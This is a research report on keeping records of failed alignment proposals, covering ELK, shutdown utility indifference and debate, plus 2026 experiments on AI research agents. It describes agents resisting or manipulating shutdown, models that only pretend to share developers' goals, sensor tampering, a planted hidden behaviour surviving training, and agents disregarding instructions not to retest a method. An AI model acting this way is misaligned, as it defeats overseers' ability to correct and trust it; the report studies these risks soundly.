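Arb Research's review for 2025 has about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, and its compilers aimed to keep track of "things which didn't pan out". But they spent only about two hours on each entry. They also organised the review by research agenda, so someone with a specific idea has to guess which agenda it belongs to, then look through the papers and critiques for a counterexample.

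*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether developers can make AI safe by combining several imperfect techniques. The answer depends on how much the techniques' failures overlap. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed in the same conditions. To assess the overlap, the paper includes a table of seven techniques against seven failure modes. The techniques include training on human ratings, debate, and methods that edit a model's internal representations. The failure modes include high cost, sudden jumps in capability, and systems that collude or only pretend to share their developers' goals.

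According to the paper, the cheap techniques that companies already use share almost all their failure modes, and six of the seven techniques are vulnerable if a system generalises dangerously from its alignment training. Debate and representation editing complement each other well, because at least one of the two is robust to each failure mode in the table except dangerous generalisation.

This table can't replace a record of counterexamples, and Dung and Mai don't present it as one. They deliberately left out failures specific to one technique, giving the example that debate judges might find lies as persuasive as truths. Obfuscated arguments are therefore missing from the debate row. In the same row, they credit debate with exposing systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals, based on the 2023 proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. But that proof requires one debater to write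 out its whole argument, a condition that a tick can't show. Neither ELK nor utility indifference has a row.

The table and the text also disagree in places. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results. According to the table, this technique does not suffer from deception or collusion, but according to the text, it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory and expect to revise it.

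### What a usable entry needs

None of these inventories asks for the same information about every failure. The following checklist is this report's own, and each item would have filled a gap described above:

1. The exact claim. A judge and an entrant who discuss two different proposals can't settle whether either one fails.
2. The assumptions. The scrambled simulator matters only if the honest reporter is much larger than the simulator.
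3. The failing case, in enough detail for a stranger to check it.
4. The scope, with examples of similar proposals that the case doesn't affect.
5. The repairs that people have tried, including the unsuccessful ones.
6. The present status, with a date.

The table applies the checklist to the main proposals in three earlier sections, as of December 2026.

| | ELK | Utility indifference | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
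| Exact claim | A reporter trained on questions people can answer will say what the predictor knows about the others, whatever the predictor is like | Compensation fixed at the agent's first action leaves it no reason to cause or prevent a shutdown | A judge can rely on debate to verify any answer that has an argument people could check step by step |
| Assumptions | The predictor's concepts differ from ours, and the developer can spend only slightly more than on an unsafe system | The agent maximises the formula exactly and can make button presses depend on how its plan turns out | The debaters have similar computing power, and neither can find the false step |
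| Failing case | A human simulator reports a safe diamond behind a fake screen | An arm presses the button whenever the plan fails | A 100-step argument contains one false step |
| Scope | Guarantees for every possible predictor, but not methods that rely on the structure of real networks | Compensation fixed in advance, but not compensation recalculated when somebody presses the button | Arguments that one error ruins and that nobody can write out in full |
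| Repairs tried | Better-informed labels, penalties on several features of the reporter, and the families in the contest | Recalculated compensation with a random device, rewards as if the agent had refused, ranked scores | Rules for debaters, writing out the whole argument, planted questions, probabilities instead of a search for the error |
| Present status | No known strategy meets the worst-case standard, and how often training produces human simulators is an open question | The 2015 formula is a dead end, the wider family is not, and obedient successors remain difficult | The broad claim is a dead end, but debate may work for stable arguments and those a debater can write out |

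Filling in a column takes several documents. For ELK, the repairs are spread over the report, the contest summary and the comments on both. For utility indifference, the scope depends on a footnote in the 2015 paper. Later writers can miss even a plainly reported failure. Commenting on someone else's draft, Holtman explained that the 2015 paper sets out criteria for corrigibility and then describes a *failed* attempt to meet them. He also asked for Armstrong's name to be put back on the list of authors, since Armstrong had invented the method.

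The status row will go out of date first, and somebody has to keep checking it. Arb Research estimates that the field is growing about 20% a year and expects that people will eventually be unable to compile such a detailed list, even with help from language models.

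## How later human researchers have used the record

A list of counterexamples helps only if people consult it before they propose something. The evidence on whether they do consists of individual cases, most of which came to light in forum comments, so it can't show how often people consult the list. It also makes the record look less useful than it is, because a researcher who drops an idea after finding the counterexample in an old paper has nothing to post.

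### A solution found in minutes

The online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts MIRI's failed search for an agent that lets people change its goal. One reader of the forum version took this as a challenge and had an idea after a few seconds. The reader had found no fault in it after a few more minutes and wrote a short post.

In the reader's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London, and on arrival he will get £1 for every minute left until midnight. Alice has a button that sends him to St Paul's Cathedral instead. When anybody presses it, a device works out how long each walk would take from where Bob is standing and adjusts his pay so he expects the same amount as before. If the bridge is 20 minutes away and the cathedral 30, he gets an extra £10, so he has no reason to steal the button or stop Alice from pressing it.

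Another researcher suggested comparing the post with Armstrong's old papers. The reader did so and recognised utility indifference and its known repair, which is to recalculate the compensation when somebody presses the button. The reader took the post down because it wasn't new.

The revived idea still had its known weakness. The reader pointed out that Bob won't spend even one second on a route that keeps both destinations close. By the same reasoning, he won't spend a second charging the receiver that tells him about the button. Armstrong had warned in 2015 that an indifferent agent might let its button fall apart. The reader claimed only to have solved the narrow problem of switching goals, and wondered why the book implied that this was still open.

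A careful reader of MIRI's account could get most of the way to this idea. In the account, a computer scientist suggests scaling the two utility functions so that the agent expects the same utility from each. MIRI objects that this works only for a moment, because a setback makes normal operation worth less and the agent then wants the button pressed. The natural next step is to redo the calculation when the button is pressed, which is Armstrong's repair, but the account doesn't mention this and goes on to a different flaw.

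The repetition wasted very little time, because a person who remembered the papers corrected it within about a day. Someone without such a contact might have spent weeks on the idea.

### What the contest entrants could have known

Repetition was also common in the 2022 contest for ELK strategies. The judges wrote in *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), that most of the 197 entries explored approaches ARC had also considered, and that they had underestimated how much the entries would converge.

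Much of this was not a failure of the record, because entrants couldn't avoid an approach that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had considered but never described in public. ARC's contest rules also offered prizes for promising ideas it had already thought of, since a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

Some entrants repeated approaches with published counterexamples. They suggested AI assistants that help people write better labels, which the ELK report covers at length, or extra sensors, which ARC had discussed in a separate post. ARC didn't count these entries. One likely reason for the repetition is that the report was hard to understand. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, called it extremely dense, noted that nobody had tested it for clarity, and said he expected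 most people to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules.

The separate post, the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, shows the record growing because people used it. Readers of the ELK report had proposed approaches that it left out, and ARC published a counterexample to each:

- **Hidden sensors.** The developer installs extra cameras that the predictor doesn't have to predict, and shows their footage to the people who label the data. A better human simulator can work out where the cameras are, predict what they will record, and say what a person who saw everything would believe.
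- **Experiments.** A second AI system designs an experiment to expose tampering, such as building an X-ray machine. But the experiment might itself do the tampering, and so make an untouched room look suspicious. The developer could count a room as suspicious only if exposing the problem takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch. Suppose that 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. An attempt of 200 steps takes 10 steps to undo, so she catches it. An attempt of 1,100 steps takes 100, about as many as tampering with an untouched room, so the most thorough tampering looks the safest.
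- **Similar plans.** People might recognise hidden tampering because a nearly identical plan leads to visible tampering. ARC imagines a system that first installs a device to cut its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code. Any small change to the plan then leads to no tampering at all, so people have nothing to compare.

Rohin Shah had already privately sent ARC a related idea, in which a model predicts what an imaginary sensor would show, and a counterexample to it. Other readers could learn of the counterexample only after somebody proposed the idea publicly. ARC then added these cases to the list that contest entries had to overcome, and paid four people between $1,000 and $5,000 for their earlier proposals.

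One of the four estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea if he had not read a comment by Scott Viteri. He then calculated Viteri's share of the credit with the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. If Viteri comes first, his comment adds nothing. If he comes second, it raises the chance of the idea from a half to one. The average is a quarter, so the winner suggested that ARC give Viteri 25% of the prize. The estimate is only one person's guess about his own thinking, but researchers seldom record how much someone else's contribution helped them.

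### The reputation of the 2015 paper

Holtman, who has worked on utility indifference since 2019, complains that people read too much into a published failure. In a forum discussion he wrote that the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues "somehow launched the myth that corrigibility is super-hard". Another participant had asked him why MIRI's impossibility results were wrong, but admitted to not being sure they existed. Holtman replied that MIRI had not proved any. The paper shows that one approach fails but proves nothing about the others.

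He is right about the proofs. The paper's proofs concern a shutdown value that the programmers fix in advance, while its case against the self-adjusting formula rests on examples. Soares and colleagues only suspected that no simple combination of the two utility functions would work, and they suggested an alternative in which the agent reasons about what would happen if nobody pressed the button.

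Holtman now thinks the formula failed because it averages over the worlds in which nobody presses the button, when it should have used the result of forcibly keeping the button unpressed. In 2019 he partly blamed the assumption that nothing in the world can alter the agent's decision procedure, but he no longer fully supports that explanation.

Holtman's claim that the paper started a myth is harder to support. One confused participant is weak evidence, and MIRI's pessimism has other sources, including workshops it never wrote up in detail. Holtman also points to strong statements that Yudkowsky made in 2022.

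A philosopher's draft paper on corrigible agents understates a published result about indifference. It says that Soares and colleagues "worry" that indifference gives an agent a reason to manage the news, but Holtman pointed out that they demonstrate this. The draft also overstates the method's limits. It describes indifference as a piecemeal method that needs new adjustments for each goal, although Armstrong's 2015 version already covers any change of goal.

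The same draft uses the record well elsewhere. Its proposed agent averages over its present utility function and the one it might have later. Suppose it can make 500 more paperclips, for a total of 1,000, or switch to a function that values each staple at 10 and make 500 staples. If it keeps its goal, its present and later functions are the same, and the average is 1,000. Switching scores 500 under the old function and 5,000 under the new one, an average of 2,750, so the agent accepts the change. But it also has a reason to manipulate people into giving it ever more generous functions. The philosopher compared this with the incentive to provoke shutdown in the 2015 paper, and looked to indifference for a way to weight the two functions that would remove the incentive to manipulate.

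### ARC's work after the ELK report

A counterexample is most useful when later researchers can learn from it which methods to stop trying. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the central problem in the ELK report into a theorem. They describe training with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which, including the agent's decisions and its reward. In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the reward can't depend on whether an answer about sunshine is true.

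Later researchers proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The same training may instead produce an agent that gives whatever answers people would judge to be true. The ELK report had given counterexamples to such strategies one at a time, and the theorem covers all of them. It does not show how often training goes wrong, and it does not apply to strategies that depend on what happens inside the agent.

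The contest produced a different obstacle for strategies that look inside the model, a human simulator scrambled by cryptographic obfuscation. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account from 2026, describes the same obstacle. If somebody could scramble a neural network this way, inspecting it after training would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms.

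This is the clearest example of a counterexample shaping a later plan. The link is partly a guess, because obfuscation comes from cryptography and ARC's researchers didn't need the contest to learn about it.

One of the contest's counterexamples may also apply to ARC's new plan. It was a counterexample to training a series of gradually better predictors, and in it a predictor acquires a second way of predicting. ARC may avoid the problem because its explanations don't have to be in human concepts, but it still has to describe each new structure with little compute when the structure first appears.

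The descriptions are meant to improve a mechanistic estimator, a program that estimates a network's average behaviour from its weights instead of from samples of its output. Suppose you check 1,000 numbers below 2³⁰ and find that 520 have an even count of prime factors and 480 have an odd count. Sampling extrapolates this to the rest, so the estimated difference is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. A mechanistic estimate starts from the assumption that even and odd counts are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. The 40 extra cases therefore don't change the estimate for the unchecked numbers, and the estimated difference is 40 in 2³⁰, or about 0.000004%.

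This estimate could be badly wrong if the starting assumptions are wrong, and ARC expects that someone could then find a structure that explains the error. ARC wants estimators that don't rely on samples because a model may behave well on every test and badly elsewhere, as the human simulator does.

In 2025 a researcher who had just left ARC published a sceptical series of posts about this agenda. He had volunteered more than a year earlier to explain it publicly, but kept putting it off because he could never describe it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. His main objection concerned facts that no study of a network can explain. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because people do, so ARC's method has to accept that fact as given. But if the method also accepts "this model always behaves nicely" as given, a deceptive model can pass.

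An ARC researcher first replied that this question could wait, but after more thought agreed that no realistic application could avoid it. In 2026 ARC gave a more definite answer, which is to explain everything the network computes and accept only simple facts about its data. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, while a rule that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model. The former researcher said he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with this answer.

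So far ARC has no example that tests this answer. The 2026 account acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and turning it into advice for an estimator, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also mostly set aside, for now, mechanistic anomaly detection, which aimed to notice when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, such as a video of a diamond that is really a picture on a screen. This is the part of the agenda closest to ELK, and nobody has stated it as a precise conjecture.

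### ARC's forecasts

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Christiano also gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change their picture, and about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. When the contest results came out, Xu told a commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post that the team was on track. He thought they had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not encountered anything like a core obstruction.

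ARC did not find a solution by the end of 2022, and no known strategy meets its standard four years later. The other half of the forecast is hard to score because there is no test for "a clear sense of why the problem is hard". The theorem by Friedl and colleagues partly explains the difficulty, but it came in June 2026 and concerns strategies that ARC already expected to fail. ARC has switched from looking for a penalty that favours honest reporters to looking for explanations of whole networks. That may be the change of picture Christiano had in mind, though it isn't necessarily progress on the original problem. His 50% estimate remains untested, since nobody has found a solution or proved that none exists.

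The newer forecasts are easier to check. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced his return as executive director and gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include automatically finding explanations for trained models and applying the method to models trained on real-world data.

He described two bets behind the plan. The first, which he thought very likely to hold, was that everything a network computes has a good explanation. The second, which he put below 50%, was that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. If the work was going to fail, he thought there was a significant chance that ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months. In the comments he conceded that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

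### Why people repeat refuted ideas

People may repeat an idea because they haven't found the record or because they disagree with it. Telling them about the earlier work should help mainly in the first case.

The reader with the London example hadn't found the record. One pointer to Armstrong's papers was enough, because the reader could see that the two solutions were almost the same. Many ELK entrants were in a similar position, though for some ideas there was nothing public to find.

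The argument over Holtman's work came more from disagreement than from readers not knowing the papers. He gave his readers a list of ten, most of which he considered sound solutions to some form of the problem, but it didn't persuade them. One called his 2019 paper a solution to a toy problem and thought it misleading to say that the technical problem was mostly solved. Another was interested only in AI systems that search for ways to reach a goal, so he didn't count designs that avoid building such an agent. Holtman was talking about meeting the 2015 criteria in a mathematical model, while his readers were talking about powerful systems that have to be trained. An index would not have settled this, though a clear statement of scope beside each result might have shortened the argument.

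Lack of time also limits how much of the record people read. The reader who called the 2019 paper a toy solution had read less than half of it, and Holtman replied that it was not the one to read first. In his list, he even suggests that people may not need to read it at all. Another participant asked which result was the strongest, because they probably had time to read only one. Coming up with an idea can take minutes, while finding out whether it is new can take days, so even people who know that the record exists have a reason to post first and let somebody else recognise the idea.

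## Experiments on whether AI researchers benefit from past results

Researchers can test whether AI agents benefit from earlier results by having the agents do the same project twice, with and without those results. Several groups tried this in 2026, mostly on problems where a computer can score each attempt, which isn't possible for ELK strategies.

### Five agents, a survey and a forum

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study by Chen and colleagues (not the Chen, Kalai and Xi who studied debate). They chose ten alignment failures that public tests can measure, including deception, power seeking, obeying jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure they picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve and had AI agents look for training methods to reduce it.

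A run began with reading. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey with one entry per method. Each entry gave the idea, when it should and shouldn't help, and a recipe detailed enough to follow. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same cycle:

1. Read the survey and the latest results, search the web, and rank a few candidate methods.
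2. Write a short paper about the best candidate before seeing any result.
3. Get the code approved by another AI system, then train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. Submit the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and post the result and the code to a forum that all five agents can read.

A method's score on each test is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model and a perfect result. The program then takes the geometric mean of the method's scores on three to five tests. A method that closes 40% of the gap on two tests and 5% on a third scores the cube root of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05, which is 20%. A method that closes none of the gap on any single test scores zero overall, even if it does well on the others.

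The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all. For each of the ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

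### Taking the earlier results away

For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with parts of the set-up missing and compared the best score after 150 scored methods.

| What the agents could use | Best score |
|---|---|
| Survey, web search and forum | 23.3% |
| Survey and web search, no forum | 17.1% |
| Survey and forum, no web search | 29.4% |
| Forum only | 20.7% |

Without the forum, the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Among agents without web search, removing the survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. But each condition was run only once, and Chen and colleagues warn that repeating a condition changes the score by more than these gaps. The agents that scored 29.4% without web search also did six points better than agents that had everything. Web search may have distracted the agents, but the difference may also be luck, and the forum's apparent benefit is about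 the same size.

Even a firm result would not show whether the agents benefited from knowing about *failures*. They posted every result to the forum, so removing the forum took away the code for the best methods along with the evidence about the worst. The survey consisted mainly of methods to copy. An agent can apply a method it reads about for reducing sycophancy, but a counterexample helps only if the agent would otherwise have tried the flawed idea.

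In these experiments, a bad method also took only half an hour on one GPU to get a low score, so a list of dead ends could not have saved much time. But somebody building on a flawed ELK strategy could lose years and never get a score that exposed the flaw. The removal tests are therefore weak evidence for or against the usefulness of counterexamples.

One of the human ideas did draw on a published negative result. Its author wanted to make a model more honest and avoided preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The author cited an experiment in which preference optimisation on a small dataset had backfired, cutting a model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. By contrast, 95% of the agents' methods against power seeking used preference optimisation, and on two other failures the agents switched to it once it scored better. The author and the agents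 may both have been right, because the warning applied to small datasets. A warning that omitted this limit could have steered the agents away from a method that worked.

### Agents that settle on the same idea

For each failure, the agents mostly converged on one training method, usually the most common one in the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed the same published approach, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

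In 30 runs, Chen and colleagues gave the agents one human researcher's proposal, with instructions to implement it faithfully and then improve it. These agents performed about as well as those in another 30 runs without a proposal. Both groups had read the same kind of survey, so the comparison shows only that it made little difference who chose the first direction.

The researchers then gave five agents five different human ideas for resisting jailbreaks, with seven runs of each arrangement. They sorted the methods into eight families and measured variety by entropy, which is 3 bits if the agents use all eight equally and 0 if they use only one. The varied teams started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of a run, every kind of team was near 0.4 bits, equivalent to 92% of the methods belonging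 to one family and 8% to another. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead.

In two further runs, an AI judge rejected any proposal it considered too predictable from the literature. The agents' scores matched or beat those of the ordinary runs. In separate audits of the trained models' behaviour, the less predictable method was much better against power seeking but worse against sycophancy. So agents that rely on the published record may sometimes miss good methods outside it.

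Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier study, from April, in which varied starting points did help. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, where a weak model teaches a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers spent a week tuning four promising published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000.

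Each agent had started with a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. When the researchers left these out, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times the human score. The suggestions may have worked better than the August study's human ideas because they were vague, but the two studies also differed in task, model and score.

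The April results also show why a record of successes should state the limits of each result. The best method scored 0.94 on maths problems that the agents had not used, but 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths and made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea in that trial and used a simple scoring method, but it concluded that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given. An agent that later reads "this method scored 0.97" would need to know which models and data produced that score.

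Repeated runs also resemble one another. Arcadia Impact's alignment team gave groups of Claude agents several research tasks and reran two of them. In one task, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model that would survive further training. Both times they found the official test too easy, built harder ones, and tried equivalent strategies. In the other, they had to gather evidence that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. The second run used a different Claude model, but in both runs the agents' main evidence was the share of a popular testing tool's code changes that Claude had written. In both runs, the agents also mostly gave up searching for new evidence.

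If a second group of agents is likely to repeat the first group's mistakes, a list of those mistakes is worth keeping and giving to the second group.

### Agents with a list of failures

*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) tests records of failed attempts. After each failure, a separate agent writes a short record of what was tried, what happened, and what to do instead, and classifies the failure's scope as local, limited to certain conditions, or general. Before its next experiment, the research agent must accept or reject each record and give a reason.

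Wang first built up 58 records, 43 of them failures, by having agents simulate a system of two interacting waves. He then set three new problems about the same system:

| Records available | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 |
| Successes only | 1 of 3 |
| Failures only | 3 of 3 |
| Both | 3 of 3 |

According to Wang, the successes were less useful because a method that works on one wave problem often breaks on the next, and the failures showed where it would break. On a different pair of equations, agents with the records solved two of four problems, and agents without them solved none.

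The numbers are tiny, and each record also recommends an alternative, so an agent that reads "this method is unstable here, use that one" receives a repair along with a counterexample. Wang's other test, on scientific programming tasks, produced smaller differences. Agents that retried a task without any record passed 31.6% of the time, and those with one record passed 36.8%. Agents given a record distilled from three failed rounds passed 47.4% of the time, against 44.7% for agents shown the raw output of all three. These percentages are consistent with a set of 38 tasks, which would make the last difference a single task.

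*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) reports that agents learn more from failed runs than from successful ones, and the most from both. The tests used crafting puzzles and simulated science tasks. One method, which stored lessons without the evidence for them, made agents worse on more than 9% of tasks when the lessons came from failures alone. The paper recommends storing failed runs with their evidence, so that an agent can check a lesson before relying on it.

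An accurate record can still hold a capable agent back. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the same five engineering tasks, each with a reference solution to beat. One agent also had notes on what earlier agents had tried. The researchers removed any attempt that had beaten the reference from the notes, so the agent could not copy it. The agent with notes made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks. On one, it started writing a library of ready-made code after 9 minutes, while the other agent took more than six hours to reach the same idea. On another, the agent without notes tried an approach that the notes listed as a dead end, abandoned it, and tried it again five and a half hours later, apparently having forgotten the first attempt.

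However, the agent with notes finished ahead on only three of the five tasks. On the fourth, speeding up a GPU calculation, it kept to the design the notes recommended, and the other agent did better by compressing the input, which the notes never mentioned. On the fifth, the agent with notes tried every alternative they named and found none that was better. When Liu and colleagues repeated these last two tasks with an older model, the notes helped. The better an agent is at finding its own solutions, the less it may gain from a record that suggests what to try.

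Agents also ignore records. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of automated experiments on Amazon's book recommendations. One agent had instructions not to retest training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) because it caused overfitting. The agent tested it at least six times anyway, and it failed every time. Agents justified such repeats by arguing that the context was different. That is sometimes a good reason to retry a failed method, but the agents had no good way to tell when it was.

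To benefit from a failed result, a researcher also has to think of something else to try. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), experts found the agents' first hypotheses cogent and interesting, but the agents struggled to come up with new approaches after experiments falsified those hypotheses.

### The argument that AI can regenerate the record

If AI systems keep improving, it may seem pointless to maintain a record of counterexamples at all. The argument has three premises:

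1. The main use of a written counterexample is to save someone the work of finding it again.
2. AI systems can find counterexamples, and doing so is getting cheaper.
3. Whoever asks for a counterexample can check the answer.

It concludes that people will soon be better off asking for a counterexample when they need one than writing counterexamples down, indexing them and looking them up.

The second premise has strong support from mathematics. By July 2026, someone using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps defined by polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. A map with such a determinant refutes the conjecture if it sends two different points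 to the same place, and anyone can check both properties with algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

Parts of the alignment record are also easy to check. Multiplying a few numbers is enough to check the counterexample in which an arm presses the shutdown button whenever a plan fails. The proof that contrast-consistent search doesn't single out truth takes a few lines of algebra. If an AI system rediscovered either result, nobody would have to trust its judgement, so the argument is a good one for results like these. Writing them down would still take little effort.

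The third premise fails for the ELK cases, because no calculation shows whether training could plausibly produce a given bad reporter. The judge and the contest entrant who discussed scrambled human simulators needed a long exchange to agree on what the case refuted. Experiments with people are another exception, because an AI system can suggest that a dishonest debater might hide a false step in a long argument, but somebody has to run debates to learn whether this deceives judges.

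*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Irving, Pfau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. The worrying ones are hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement is often wrong, such as deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a much more capable one.

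Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research on such tasks to contain unnoticed errors, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the errors people catch and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make kinds of mistakes that reviewers aren't used to looking for, or rely on arguments people cannot follow.

The errors may also be correlated, because agents share training data and often the same weights. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is safe. If all ten depend on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, together they give little more evidence than one. Similarly, a developer who asks ten copies of a model to regenerate counterexamples to her proposal might take comfort when none finds a flaw, but copies with the same blind spot will all miss the same flaw. The agents' tendency to settle on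 the same methods in the August study and in Arcadia Impact's reruns makes this a reasonable fear but doesn't prove it, since agents can share a favourite method without sharing a blind spot.

A defender of the argument could reply that human researchers share blind spots too, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human alignment research also contains undetected errors. Most of their paper concerns overall safety assessments, which combine many pieces of evidence and are usually much harder to check than a single counterexample. A mistaken counterexample from a model may also do less harm than a missed one, because researchers lose a good idea only until somebody notices the mistake, whereas a missed flaw may lead them to rely on a bad idea.

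People usually correct errors of judgement by trying things out. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the same institute, explains why this may not work for alignment. A company can judge a research idea by whether it eventually improves a benchmark or profits, but nobody can safely release a possibly misaligned superintelligence to see whether an alignment method worked. Safer substitutes, such as asking people whether the research looks good, may not measure whether the method works. A commenter replied that people also find it hard to do alignment research without a measurable goal. That is true, but it gives us reason to doubt human judgement too and doesn't make a model's judgement more trustworthy.

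The first premise is also too narrow. Someone who regenerates only the failing case still has to work out how broadly it applies and which repairs fail. Researchers testing whether an AI system can find flaws also need a set of known flaws.

### How well models judge conceptual arguments

Researchers have begun to measure the judgement on which the third premise depends. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains short texts that defend positions on AI safety, decision theory, ethics and similar subjects, along with critiques of each text. Most of the questions these texts address have no known answer, but experts can often agree on whether a critique is good. Each critique is rated on several scales, including how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target, and whether its claims are correct.

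In one position, a moral conclusion is supposed to follow from two plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4 rated the critique's strength at 0.9 and its correctness at 1. A better critique, which the experts rated at or near 1, is that the second premise contains the moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

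The critique has the right target and sounds plausible, but it finds the fault in the wrong place. This kind of mistake would matter in judging an ELK counterexample.

The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model's score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. Because experts disagree with one another, a perfect judge would score only about 85. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines this score, weighted at 60%, with tests of decision theory and of whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable total is about 91. On 10 August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the best total, 73.6. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues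 loosely expected the best models to approach the ceiling on the critiques within about a year.

These scores may overstate how well models would handle new counterexamples, because a judge can do well partly by recognising style. Most critiques written by models are weak, and the long ones written by the researchers are nearly always strong. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that a model trained on the expert ratings improved mainly at spotting poor critiques, many of them written by models. It kept its advantage when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so it had learned more than style.

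The index also tests only how well models rate existing critiques. To regenerate a counterexample, a model must also think of it. Cooper and colleagues can test this by having one model write a new critique and another rate it after seeing several expert ratings, but they had not yet added this test to the index.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether written counterexamples help AI agents find the flaws in a set of alignment proposals. Bowkis and colleagues suggest starting with research that people finished after a model's training data ends. The model cannot have memorised this research, so it can serve as a hard-to-supervise task with a known answer.

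An experimenter would collect alignment proposals published after that date in which someone has since found a clear flaw. The first version of the 2025 paper on prover–estimator debate, which contains a faulty theorem, would be a good test item. The agents would look for mistakes in it without access to the correction.

The experimenter would divide the agents into four groups, each with the same model, time and computing budget:

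| Group | What it reads besides the proposal |
|---|---|
| No record | Background material of similar length that contains no counterexamples |
| Methods only | Earlier proposals, without their refutations |
| Counterexamples only | Earlier refutations, each with its scope and the repairs that failed |
| Both | Earlier proposals and their refutations |

The two middle groups separate the effect of methods from that of counterexamples, which the August study could not do. The refutations could follow the six-part checklist for a usable entry. A further group might get the same cases without a statement of their scope, to see whether agents then apply them too widely.

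A harder problem is that most of the record is already in the training data. A model that has read the ELK report may remember the human simulator without being shown it, so the groups with and without the record would differ only in whether they had the text in front of them. The experimenter could use refutations published after the model's cut-off date, though there are fewer of those. Or she could use an older model, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest for some of their own experiments. More finished research would then fall after the cut-off, but the results would be less informative about today's best models. Contrast-consistent search, which dates from 2022, would require an even older model, which would probably be too weak to be interesting.

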